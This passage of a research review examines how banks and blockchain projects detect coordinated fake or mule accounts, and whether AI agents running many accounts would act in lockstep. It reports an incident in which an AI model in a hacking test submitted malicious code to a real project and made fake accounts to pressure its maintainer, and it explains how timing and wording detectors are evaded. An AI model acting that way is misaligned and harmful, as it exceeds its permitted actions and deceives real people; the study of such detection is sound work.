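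This restriction seriously hinders lockstep detection. In the invented payments table, accounts 2, 4 and 6 each look ordinary, and only comparing them reveals the pattern. If banks may compare accounts only after one looks risky, they will never compare these three.

### The case against pooling

There are good reasons for the restriction. Payments can reveal a person's illnesses, religion, politics and relationships, and almost everyone in a pooled database would be innocent. The Dutch data protection authority warned in 2022 that a bill to permit joint monitoring would allow mass surveillance by banks. A central database would also be a valuable target for thieves.

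Sharing can also make mistakes worse. If one bank wrongly closes a customer's account, the customer can usually go to another, but a shared list could shut them out of every bank. In Hertha's combined version, about half of the flagged accounts were innocent.

One response is for banks to compare data without revealing it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Preventing Financial Fraud Across Different Jurisdictions with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes a system in which one institution sends an encrypted query, the others compute encrypted answers from their own records, and only the first institution can decrypt the combined result.

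Such methods vary widely in how much data they send and how long they take to run. Tian and colleagues convert each account's list of payments into short fingerprints that tend to match when the lists are similar. One institution stores its fingerprints in a *Bloom filter*, a compact table that can be checked for a fingerprint without listing its contents. On synthetic datasets with up to seven million transactions, each institution sent 13 to 75 MiB of data and computed for 7 seconds to three and a half minutes.

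Full encryption is much slower. In *Privacy-Preserving GNN Inference on Financial Transaction Graphs via Homomorphic Encryption*, Bilgi, Mutluergil and colleagues (2026) ran a laundering detector on encrypted payment details. Checking one payment took 5.31 seconds on a consumer graphics card, or 1.65 seconds per payment in batches of 16. These times exclude encryption, decryption and network delays. The encrypted and unencrypted versions gave the same answer 99.25% of the time.

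At 1.65 seconds each, one card could check 10,000 flagged payments a day in less than five hours. Checking ten million payments a day would take about 190 cards running around the clock, which a group of large banks could afford. But the design still reveals to the central server which coded accounts pay each other, and a bank must identify a payment as suspicious before it can be checked.

A less demanding way to protect privacy is to share very little data and add random noise to it. In a separate artificial task, Losavio and colleagues tested noise that shifted each account's payment count by about 20 on average, when no account had more than 80 payments. The counts kept about 90% of their benefit. Sharing the model's more detailed internal descriptions of accounts worked less well, because the benefit disappeared before there was enough noise to give strong protection. *Federated Layer-Wise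 Exchange for Cross-Client Money Laundering Pattern Detection* (2026) proposes sharing such descriptions and acknowledges that privacy noise would make them less useful.

The fingerprint method could probably be adapted to look for lockstep behavior, although Tian and colleagues didn't try this. Each bank would turn each payment into a label such as "payee W, Monday, 2 to 3 p.m." and fingerprint each account's set of labels. Accounts 2 and 4 would have identical fingerprints even at different banks, and account 6 would share three of its four labels with them. The banks would need overlapping time slots, like SynchroTrap's, to match payments made just before and just after the hour.

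The privacy protection would be weaker than it sounds, because payees and hours are easy to guess. A curious bank could fingerprint a guessed set of payments and test whether any customer of another bank had made them.

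## What do blockchains show about one operator with many wallets?

A *blockchain* is a public ledger of transactions that many computers maintain together, and a *wallet* is an account on it. Anyone can create a wallet without giving a name, so one controller can open thousands with a short script.

Blockchains offer the closest available test of whether analysts can find one controller behind many financial accounts. Unlike a bank's records, a public blockchain shows every payment, so when a detector misses a group of wallets, the cause is usually not missing records.

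The main exception is money that passes through an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrencies and pools its customers' funds. The ledger shows a deposit and a withdrawal, but only the exchange knows whether the same customer made both. The ledger also contains no IP addresses or device identifiers.

Many controllers open wallets to profit from *airdrops*, in which a project gives free tokens to people who have used its service. A project can count wallets but not people, so someone with 100 wallets may collect 100 shares. Projects try to remove these Sybil wallets before handing out the tokens.

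### The first payment and the last

A new wallet can't make transactions until someone sends it money, because every transaction costs a small fee. Controllers often fund a new wallet from another one they own, which leaves a permanent link between the two on the ledger.

The Arbitrum Foundation looked for such links before it gave away its ARB token in March 2023. (Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains.) The foundation built two graphs with wallets as nodes. The first linked two wallets if either had sent money to the other. The second kept only the first transfer of ether, Ethereum's currency, into each wallet and the last transfer out. These two transfers suggest who funded the wallet and who collected the money at the end.

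Suppose a controller sends ether from wallet H to 50 new wallets, uses each of them enough to qualify for the airdrop, and then moves what is left to wallet K. The second graph has 50 links from H and 50 links to K, so all 52 wallets form one connected group, whether the 50 wallets acted in the same minute or over a year. If the controller funded them through an exchange instead, they would still be connected through K.

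Unrelated people can also have the same funder, since one exchange may send thousands of customers their first ether. The foundation therefore removed exchanges and other known services from the graphs, and some further addresses by hand. It then split the large groups with a standard algorithm and looked for known patterns, such as transfers among more than 20 addresses, a common source of funds or similar activity.

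According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Sybil accounts*, each cluster then counted as a single recipient. The blockchain security company Beosin (2023) describes two of the clusters, with 110 and 56 eligible addresses. Under this rule, they would together have received two shares instead of 166.

The foundation's description of its method gives neither the number of addresses it caught nor an error rate. crypto.news' *Arbitrum airdrop marred by Sybil attacks* reports an estimate by X-explore, an outside security researcher, that at least 4,000 Sybil groups still received 253 million tokens, or 21.8% of the airdrop. If so, the foundation's method missed many Sybils. But X-explore also had to infer who owned the wallets, so part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a Sybil.

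### Confessions, bounties and appeals

Almost six million addresses had used LayerZero, a service that connects different blockchains, by May 2024. That month, *Addressing Sybil Activity* (Mitch, 2024) asked controllers to report their own Sybil wallets. Those who did so within 14 days would keep 15% of their planned tokens. Wallets that LayerZero identified later would get nothing, and an outsider who exposed a wallet would receive 10% of its tokens.

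A controller who cared only about the expected number of tokens should have confessed if the chance of getting caught was above 85%. ForkLog quotes LayerZero's chief executive as saying that controllers had reported about 100,000 of their own addresses by May 13. Some of them must have thought detection was very likely, unless they were unusually cautious or reported only their most exposed wallets.

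These confessions are better evidence than most Sybil labels, because the owner had to sign a message with each wallet's secret key. LayerZero could estimate its recall by checking how many of the confessed wallets its analysts had flagged independently. The estimate would probably be too high, since the best-hidden controllers had the least reason to confess.

LayerZero's first public list of potential sybil addresses had 803,093 entries, according to Patrick's *LayerZero readies sybil ‘bounty hunting’ effort, spots 800k addresses in airdrop scheme*. Qureshi's *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List* notes that the list was preliminary.

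Outsiders could then report wallets that weren't on the list. LayerZero required each report to cover at least 20 addresses, prove that one person or entity controlled them all, and use a method unlikely to misclassify real users. A successful report on 20 similar wallets would earn as much as two of the wallets would have received, so people had a reason to make accusations. According to ForkLog, LayerZero received more than 3,000 reports and 30,000 appeals within hours.

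The number of appeals doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, because guilty controllers lose little by appealing and innocent owners may never learn that their wallets are on the list.

Linea, another network built on Ethereum, hired the analytics company Nansen to check 1,297,203 addresses. Polk's *Linea Airdrop Sybil Detection* reports that Nansen first flagged 654,443 of them, or 50%. Because many ordinary users have several wallets, Nansen then raised its thresholds to tolerate smaller groups of addresses. This reduced the flagged total to 516,960, or 40%, and made about 137,000 addresses eligible.

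| Airdrop | Addresses considered | Addresses flagged | Group size targeted | Result for flagged wallets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | Not stated | Not stated | More than 20 in one pattern | One share per cluster |
| LayerZero | About 6 million | 803,093 on the first list | At least 20 in outside reports | No tokens, or 15% after a confession |
| Linea | 1,297,203 | 516,960 | Typically about 20 | No tokens, with a right to dispute |

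A controller with 15 wallets would probably have been safe under Linea's approach, even if all the wallets behaved identically. Nansen checked random samples of clusters by hand and says it favored precision over recall, but Polk gives no figure for either.

### Did the model learn the old rules?

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report both figures in *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops*. Most of the researchers worked for the exchange Binance, and they trained a tree model on 193,701 addresses from one of its airdrops. Of these addresses, 23,240 (12%) had Sybil labels.

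The model uses 75 numbers for each address. Seven concern time, such as when the address first received money for fees, first made a transaction and first took part in the airdrop's activities. The others describe amounts and connections, including those of wallets up to two transfers away.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Model with data on nearby wallets | 94% | 92% |
| Clustering method from the company Trusta | 80% | 82% |
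| Same type of model with simpler data | 78% | 72% |

These results depend on labels that came from a similar process. Binance's staff picked out suspicious addresses through clustering and manual analysis, then took back their rewards. An address kept its Sybil label if its owner didn't appeal or lost the appeal. So the 92% is the share of these labeled Sybils that the model also caught. As in the Indian mule data, any group that the earlier process missed counted as innocent.

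The appeals added some independent evidence, since owners could explain themselves. But treating silence as guilt is risky when the reward is small, because people may not bother to appeal.

The three most informative time features were the dates of the first fee money, the first transaction and the first airdrop activity. These dates may identify particular controllers' campaigns rather than behavior common to controllers in general. If so, the model might do worse on a new campaign, as the Indian mule model might on a new network. Liu and colleagues also excluded addresses active for more than a year, so the test doesn't cover the most patient controllers.

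As with the mule models, precision would fall if Sybils were rarer. If one address in 1,000 were a Sybil, precision would be about 11%.

### Similar behavior without a money trail

A controller can break the funding link between wallets by withdrawing money from an exchange to each one separately. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (Bartnicki and Chudziak, 2026) therefore compares wallets without using transfers between them.

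They turn each wallet's history into a string of symbols that can record the time since the previous transaction and the type of action. They then measure how well an ordinary file-compression program, gzip, can shrink two histories together:

distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y),

where C is the compressed size. Suppose two histories compress to 100 and 110 bytes. If they repeat the same patterns, the two together might take 130 bytes, for a distance of 30/110, or 0.27. If they have little in common, they might take 205 bytes, for a distance of 0.95.

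Bartnicki and Chudziak took their Sybil labels from an airdrop by Hop, a service that moves money between blockchains. When they compared wallets using only the gaps between transactions, a random pair of Sybil wallets was more alike than a random pair of ordinary wallets about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the type of action raised the figure to 84%.

So timing carries a signal even without a visible money trail. But this test compares Sybils as a class and doesn't check whether the most similar wallets had the same controller, and the wallets of two strangers who run the same script would also look alike. The labels may also favor the method, because *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms* (2025) lists uniform behavior among the patterns in groups that people reported to Hop and LayerZero.

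### Wallets that trade with each other

Polymarket is a site where people bet on future events by trading shares that pay a dollar if an outcome occurs. In *wash trading*, a controller trades between their own wallets or with accomplices, which raises trading volume without changing the group's overall position. Polymarket charged no fees and checked no identities during the period studied, and many users expected an airdrop that would reward active traders.

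Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for groups of wallets that repeatedly open and close positions, mostly against each other. Each wallet gets a starting score between 0 and 1. This is the share of its trading that took place in markets where it closed a position at least once, selling at least 99.5% of its largest holding. The program then repeatedly updates every wallet's score:

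new score = ½ × (starting score + average score of its trading partners),

where the average gives more weight to partners with whom the wallet traded more. The scores eventually settle at fixed values.

Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other score ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. A professional trader may also close every position, but will mostly trade with ordinary customers. If those customers' scores average 0.2, the trader scores ½ × (1 + 0.2) = 0.6. The program flags a trade only if both wallets score above a threshold, which is between 0.8 and 0.99 depending on the market. It picks the threshold that best separates the suspicious wallets' trades from everyone else's.

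The program flagged 24% of the 29 billion shares traded between November 2022 and October 2025. For 14% of wallets, it flagged more than half their trading. The flagged portion of weekly trading peaked at about 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by June 2025 and rose to about 20% in early October 2025. The researchers didn't suggest that Polymarket itself was responsible (Fortune, 2025).

### Checking the trading groups

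No list of confirmed wash trades exists, so Sirolly and colleagues looked for other evidence that wallets belonged together, including similar display names and direct transfers of USDC, a digital dollar. One network of 1,028 wallets had traded $407 million, mostly on sports, and lost only $511. Its money came from a single wallet that had sent about $5,000 to each of six others within four hours. The program flagged 99.9% of the network's trading without using these transfers, which is strong evidence that trading patterns can reveal a real group.

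The transfers couldn't show who owned the first wallet, because its own money had come through two exchanges.

The program did less well on some of the other groups:

| Group | Wallets | Trading within the group that the program flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lander | 109,142 | 93% |
| TenChar | 43,011 | 91% |
| 81chain | 1,823 | 56% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | 9% |
| monasa | 1,816 | 0% |

The high figures may somewhat overstate how well the program works. Sirolly and colleagues found some of the groups by starting with a few suspects and adding the wallets that traded with them most, which is close to the pattern the program detects.

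The wallet called monasa sold 12,000 shares to three other wallets and bought them back, repeating this 280 times. It escaped detection because it always kept at least 3,000 shares, so it never counted as closing its position. Wallet creation times would have exposed the group, since the 1,811 wallets that traded with monasa in this way were all created within 18 minutes of each other.

### Money trail or timing?

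The movement of money seems to have been the main basis for grouping wallets. Arbitrum started from transfers. *Trusta’s AI and Machine Learning Framework for Robust Sybil Resistance in Airdrops* describes the same order, in which transfers produce the groups and a comparison of behavior then removes wallets that don't fit. On Polymarket, the main evidence was which wallets traded with each other.

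Timing was less useful for forming groups in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (Gafarov, 2026), which studied 15.9 million trades over 88 hours on pump.fun, a site where anyone can create a token. Linking wallets that bought the same tokens merged them into one giant cluster, much like the chaining problem in SynchroTrap. Combining shared purchases with evidence such as common funding, direct transfers and money collected in one place produced 23,710 separate groups. Gafarov claims that the wallets in each group were coordinated, but not that they had one owner.

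A short time window can also miss much of a group's activity. On Polymarket, pairs of wallets that opened and then closed positions against each other accounted for 14.6% of all shares traded. With a three-minute limit, the figure dropped to 7.5%.

Still, timing mattered in Binance's model and would have exposed monasa's partners. To measure how much each signal contributes, researchers would need to run the same detector with and without that signal on wallets whose owners are known.

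### What carries over to bank accounts

Identity checks make large groups of accounts much more expensive. A wallet costs almost nothing to create, but the man in the Singaporean mule case was allegedly promised 1,500 Singapore dollars per bank account. At that price, a group the size of Lander would cost about 164 million Singapore dollars. Someone with many bank accounts would therefore probably have dozens rather than thousands, and the airdrop searches are least informative about groups that small.

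Identity checks don't seem to have kept Sybils out of airdrops. Linea's 1.3 million addresses had already been through a "proof of humanity" check, yet Nansen flagged 40% of them. Binance's airdrop involved a token meant for customers who had passed its identity check, but 12% of the addresses in the data had Sybil labels. Some of those labels may be wrong, and Linea's check was probably weaker than a bank's. But the results are consistent with controllers using other people's identities, as they do with mule accounts.

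A shared funding source would be weaker evidence at a bank than on a blockchain. A new wallet needs money before it can transact, and the cheapest source is often the controller. But a mule's bank account may already hold the mule's salary, and the stolen money arrives from unconnected victims. An employer also pays thousands of unrelated people, so a bank would have to exclude common payers, as Arbitrum excluded exchanges.

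The cash-out link should carry over better, because a controller eventually wants the money somewhere they can use it. *Airdrops* (2023) shows the Sybil wallets in the Gemstone airdrop sending their tokens to a single privately built exchange. FlowScope looks for similar convergence in bank transfers. A bank loses the trail when the money reaches another bank, but it can compare devices and internet connections, which the airdrop investigators couldn't see on the ledger.

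## Would one AI agent running many accounts act in lockstep?

One AI agent running many accounts might act in lockstep by default, but it wouldn't have to. The Facebook researchers suggested that accounts move together because their controllers have limited resources and customers with targets and deadlines. An agent greatly reduces the human time needed to operate the accounts, but most of the other constraints remain. It may also add a new cause of synchrony, since copies of one model can respond to the same event in the same way.

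Whether the accounts act in lockstep depends largely on how the agent works. If a single program plans for all the accounts, it can coordinate them closely or make them behave differently. If a separate copy runs each account, the copies may act alike without any plan to.

### Which shortages remain?

| Reason to act together | Does it still apply to an AI agent? |
|---|---|
| Workers' time | Much less |
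| Few accounts and identities | Yes, especially at a bank |
| Few devices and connections | Yes |
| Shared start-up money | Yes, unless the accounts already hold money |
| Few places to cash out | Yes, if a person wants to spend the money |
| Deadlines | Depends on the task |
| A common target | Depends on the task |

The clearest difference between a human controller and an AI agent is the labor required. A person who spends five minutes on each of fifty accounts needs more than four hours for one round, so the accounts' actions cluster in that person's working hours. An AI agent can operate any of the accounts at any hour.

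The security company Wiz, cited in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), found that about 17,000 people ran the 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. That is an average of 88 agents per person. The registration count overstates how active the agents were, because anyone could register them in bulk with a simple script. Only 55,932 agents appear in the two weeks of posts and comments that Li studied.

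Bank accounts remain scarce because each one needs an identity that passes the bank's checks. If a program operates fifty accounts from one data center, the bank may see fifty customers on the same connection in its log. Device farms, racks of phones controlled by one operator, can supply separate devices, but someone still has to pay for every phone.

As with crypto wallets, a common source of start-up money or a common place to cash out can link the accounts. But an agent that only held its money, or spent it on computing, might never cash out. Payments to the same large cloud provider would be weak evidence of a link, because many honest customers make them too.

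Launderers move stolen funds quickly because a bank may freeze them, but a controller has no such deadline for money its accounts earned honestly.

### Tasks without a common target

A seller of Likes needs a different account for every Like on a Page, but one account can receive any number of payments. A controller that uses accounts to hold or earn money may therefore have no reason to make two of them deal with the same people.

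Limits per target, like those of CopyCatch and SynchroTrap, may not restrict a controller's total gain when its accounts have different targets. Suppose an agent runs 200 accounts, and each earns 50 Singapore dollars a week by translating documents for its own clients. The controller receives 10,000 dollars a week, but no client pays two of the accounts. If a freelance marketplace passes on the payments, all 200 accounts share a payer, but thousands of honest freelancers share it too.

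The price of accounts is a stronger limit in this example. At the 1,500 Singapore dollars allegedly promised per account in the mule case, 200 accounts would cost 300,000 dollars, or 30 weeks of earnings.

Stolen money is different because it usually has to reach a particular destination. An agent that moved it through 200 accounts to one exchange would create the kind of flow FlowScope looks for, even if the accounts never acted at the same time.

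### Human delays and software delays

A simple model illustrates how much recruited mules' delays could spread out their actions. Suppose a controller sends every account the same instruction at once, and each account acts after a random delay that follows an exponential distribution, so most delays are short and a few are long. The average delays below are invented.

| Average delay | Pairs acting within five minutes of each other | Pairs acting within an hour |
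|---|---|---|
| One minute (software) | 99% | 100% |
| One hour (attentive mules) | 8% | 63% |
| Six hours (busy mules) | 1% | 15% |

Software that carried out every instruction immediately would therefore be much easier to catch than a network of people, who can't avoid delays. But software can also be designed to wait. According to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), recent studies have found that coordinated social media accounts already adjust the intervals between their posts.

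### Groups of agents on Moltbook

The forum Moltbook provides some evidence of how real agents behave when one person runs several. Its agents typically used OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent every four hours or more to read the forum and decide whether to post. If every agent had followed this cycle, each agent's posts would have been evenly spaced. Li found fairly regular spacing for only 15% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts. Another 55% posted very irregularly, which Li attributes to people prompting them.

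*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' activity peaked during North American and European business hours. Many of the agents therefore seem to have depended on human attention, and their timing partly reflected their owners' working hours.

Four accounts produced about a third of all comments in Li's data. On the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and three quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Li attributes this to one script that worked through the posts and commented from each account in turn. If so, the accounts acted together because the program was simplest to write that way, not because the controller was short of machines.

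The four accounts may not have had one controller. Their comments varied more than those of ordinary agents, and Li accepts that there may have been several operators. The median first comment on Moltbook came 16 seconds after the post, according to Zhang and colleagues, so independent programs that answered every new post could have commented within seconds of each other.

Zhang and colleagues also applied a measure similar to SynchroTrap's to 27,270 agents, comparing the ten-minute windows in which each agent was active. For the most similar pair, 61 of 64 windows matched. But only 160 pairs had a similarity above 0.5, so this test picked out at most 320 agents, or about 1%.

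Other clues turned up more possible coordination. One group had 141 numbered variants of the same name, and 136 agents posted an identical message to create digital tokens. Overall, 13.7% of agents showed at least one possible sign of coordination, though some signs were weak. For example, an agent that replies to its own posts isn't necessarily part of a group. Without a list of owners, nobody could tell how many commonly controlled pairs the timing test missed.

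### An agent that made its own accounts

In July 2026, an AI model created fake accounts without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given several models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

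*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst run, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the exercise, then created several fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The Record reports that the model used anonymization tools to get past bot checks on GitHub, which hosted the project, and posted endorsements from the fake accounts. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

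The accounts also outlasted the run that created them. AISI's *Incident Report* says that one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents found and used them. This complicates the idea of a single controller, because successive copies of a model with the same task came to use the same accounts without any person or central program arranging it.

AISI discovered the incident because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. A lockstep detector might well have missed the accounts, because there were only a few and their shared purpose was to get one code change accepted. CopyCatch, for example, looks for accounts that share several targets.

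In this case, the task gave the accounts a common target because several apparent supporters had to back the same change. The model could also create accounts easily, which would be much harder at a bank. The conditions were also unusual. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that an error in the instructions ruled out the intended solution, which made the exercise very difficult or impossible within the rules.

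Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the situation in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Even with all 16 included, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Anthropic's later model Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in these replays, possibly in part because it suspected more often that it was in an alignment test.

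These replays measured attacks on software, not account creation, but they still suggest that a bank or user shouldn't rely on written instructions alone to keep an agent within its permitted accounts.

### Copies of one model

Separate agents may act together simply because they are alike. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) reviews several measurements of this, including findings that eight language models' stock-price predictions tended to move together and that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

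If every pair of forecasters has the same correlation *r*, then *k* forecasters are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. If the figure of 1.4 comes from this standard formula, *r* is about 0.68. At that correlation, even 1,000 forecasters would be worth fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

The same review cites a simulated market in which AI traders that had read the same misleading commentary mispriced assets together. The more capable models acted more alike, so better agents may sometimes be more synchronized. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) argues that this shared behavior leaves a risk that investors can't remove by diversifying.

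*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) applies the idea to personal finance. It models clients whose wealth-management agents run on a few underlying models and use the same market data, so the agents may all sell at once. But these clients are independent, so similar decisions may show only that their accounts use the same model. If one controller's 50 agents sold the same stock in the same minute as 5,000 other customers' agents, a detector would need other evidence, such as a common source of funds, to identify the 50.

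Shared schedules cause a similar problem. Suppose two strangers' agents each log in to a bank every four hours from the same provider's IP address, starting at random times. The gap between their logins stays constant, so with SynchroTrap's one-hour window there is a 50% chance that all their logins match. SynchroTrap could then join most of the provider's customers into one cluster, as it can at other busy IP addresses.

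### Stopping together

If all of a controller's agents depend on one provider, they should stop when that provider has an outage. A detector could look for accounts that repeatedly go quiet together, but this works only for busy accounts, because less active ones are often quiet by chance. The table shows how often an unaffected account would be quiet during an outage, assuming it acts at random times.

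| Normal actions per week | Quiet throughout one three-hour outage | Quiet throughout ten such outages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 17% |
| 168 (one per hour) | 5% | Almost never |

Even ten outages provide only modest evidence about an account that makes ten payments a week, though they would provide much more about one that logs in hourly. But the outages would again identify the provider, not the controller, because they would also stop independent customers' agents.

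Recovery from an outage might be more revealing if a person had to restart the agents one by one. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after a security breach, and its agents needed new credentials before they could return. Li used their return to test which agents people were operating by hand. The results are hard to use because Li reports in one place that human-operated agents returned first and in another that automated agents did.

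### Do agents converge on the same targets?

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated social network of 50 AI agents. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts. The researchers ran three 50-round simulations under each of three conditions.

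| Condition for the ten campaign agents | Share of their re-shares that went to each other's posts | Similarity of the posts they re-shared |
|---|---|---|
| Knew only the goal | 82% | 0.28 |
| Also knew who their teammates were | 96% | 0.31 |
| Planned together every five rounds | 94% | 0.35 |

The similarity among ordinary agents was 0.11. Each campaign agent had nine teammates among the other 49 agents, so if it had picked agents at random, only 18% of its re-shares would have gone to teammates. Even agents that didn't know who their teammates were re-shared them much more often than that, presumably because the teammates' posts promoted the same candidate.

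This is good evidence that agents with the same goal can converge on the same targets without a plan. We can't tell from it whether they would also act at the same times, because the simulation gave every agent a turn in every round. The task also encouraged convergence, since all ten agents had to promote one candidate and one hashtag. Fifty agents told to earn money might each look for different customers.

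### A test of detectors on AI-run campaigns

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured how well detectors find AI-run groups. The researchers took real messages from 195 public Telegram channels and added campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 artificial channels. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each artificial channel, plus either one or four posts that pushed a fictional story. The researchers tried 20 kinds of campaign and generated each three times.

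Their synchrony detector looked for pairs of channels that posted in the same two-minute periods more often than their activity levels would predict. Other detectors compared the wording or meaning of posts. Each percentage below is the chance that a random campaign channel ranked above a random real one, so guessing would give 50%.

| What the detector compared | Type of campaign | Result |
|---|---|---|
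| Timing | All channels post within five minutes | 95–97% |
| Timing | Posts spread over six hours | 42–54% |
| Exact wording | Copied text | 100% |
| Exact wording | Each channel rewrites the text | 36–53% |
| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 100% |
| Meaning | One vaguely worded campaign post a day | 87–94% |

The result in the last row is weaker than it looks. In those quiet campaigns, an analyst who checked only the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel on average, because some real channels resembled each other more closely than the campaign channels did.

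The timing results show that a synchrony detector's accuracy depends heavily on how the controller schedules posts. When the posts were spread over six hours, with the same number of channels and the same kind of message, the detector did no better than chance. A longer matching window might have caught some of these campaigns, but it would also have produced more false matches. The researchers set the timing themselves, so the experiment doesn't show which schedule an agent would choose.

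Antonakaki and Ioannidis also added campaigns to a simulated Telegram in which AI agents wrote the ordinary channels' posts too. Every detector failed in this version. The detector that compared meaning had to flag between 62 and 72 of the 120 ordinary channels to catch 80% of the campaign channels. The detectors failed mainly because the simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times more alike than real ones. Campaign channels also published more ordinary posts in this version, which diluted the signal.

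*Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes a basic assumption of lockstep detection, that genuine users' actions are at least somewhat unique. If many honest customers let similar agents run their accounts, that assumption weakens, and a controlled group may no longer stand out.

### How far does this carry over to payments?

Spreading out actions should weaken a timing detector at a bank too, since the effect doesn't depend on what the actions are. Comparing meaning is less likely to succeed there, because a bank payment usually contains little text. A bank would have to compare payees, amounts and the order of transactions instead. Bartnicki and Chudziak's comparison of wallet histories suggests that such patterns carry some information, but they didn't test whether that information identifies a particular controller.

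An agent can write any number of posts at almost no cost, but every payment needs money and a recipient. A shared source of money or a shared recipient could link accounts even if they act at different times.

Controlled accounts would be far rarer at a bank than in these experiments. In a typical *TeleTwin* campaign, about one channel in 20 was controlled. For the louder campaigns, the best detector caught 80% of those channels and flagged at most 0.3% of the real channels. Suppose it had the same error rates at a bank where one controller ran 50 of a million accounts. It would catch 40 of them but could also flag about 3,000 innocent customers, in which case its precision would be just over 1%.

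None of these studies ran a lockstep detector on bank or payment accounts operated by an AI agent, so any estimate for that case is an extrapolation. Researchers could test this directly by giving one agent many accounts in a simulated bank and letting it choose when and whom to pay. Some of the bank's ordinary customers should use the same model, because otherwise the detector might succeed just by recognizing which accounts an AI runs.
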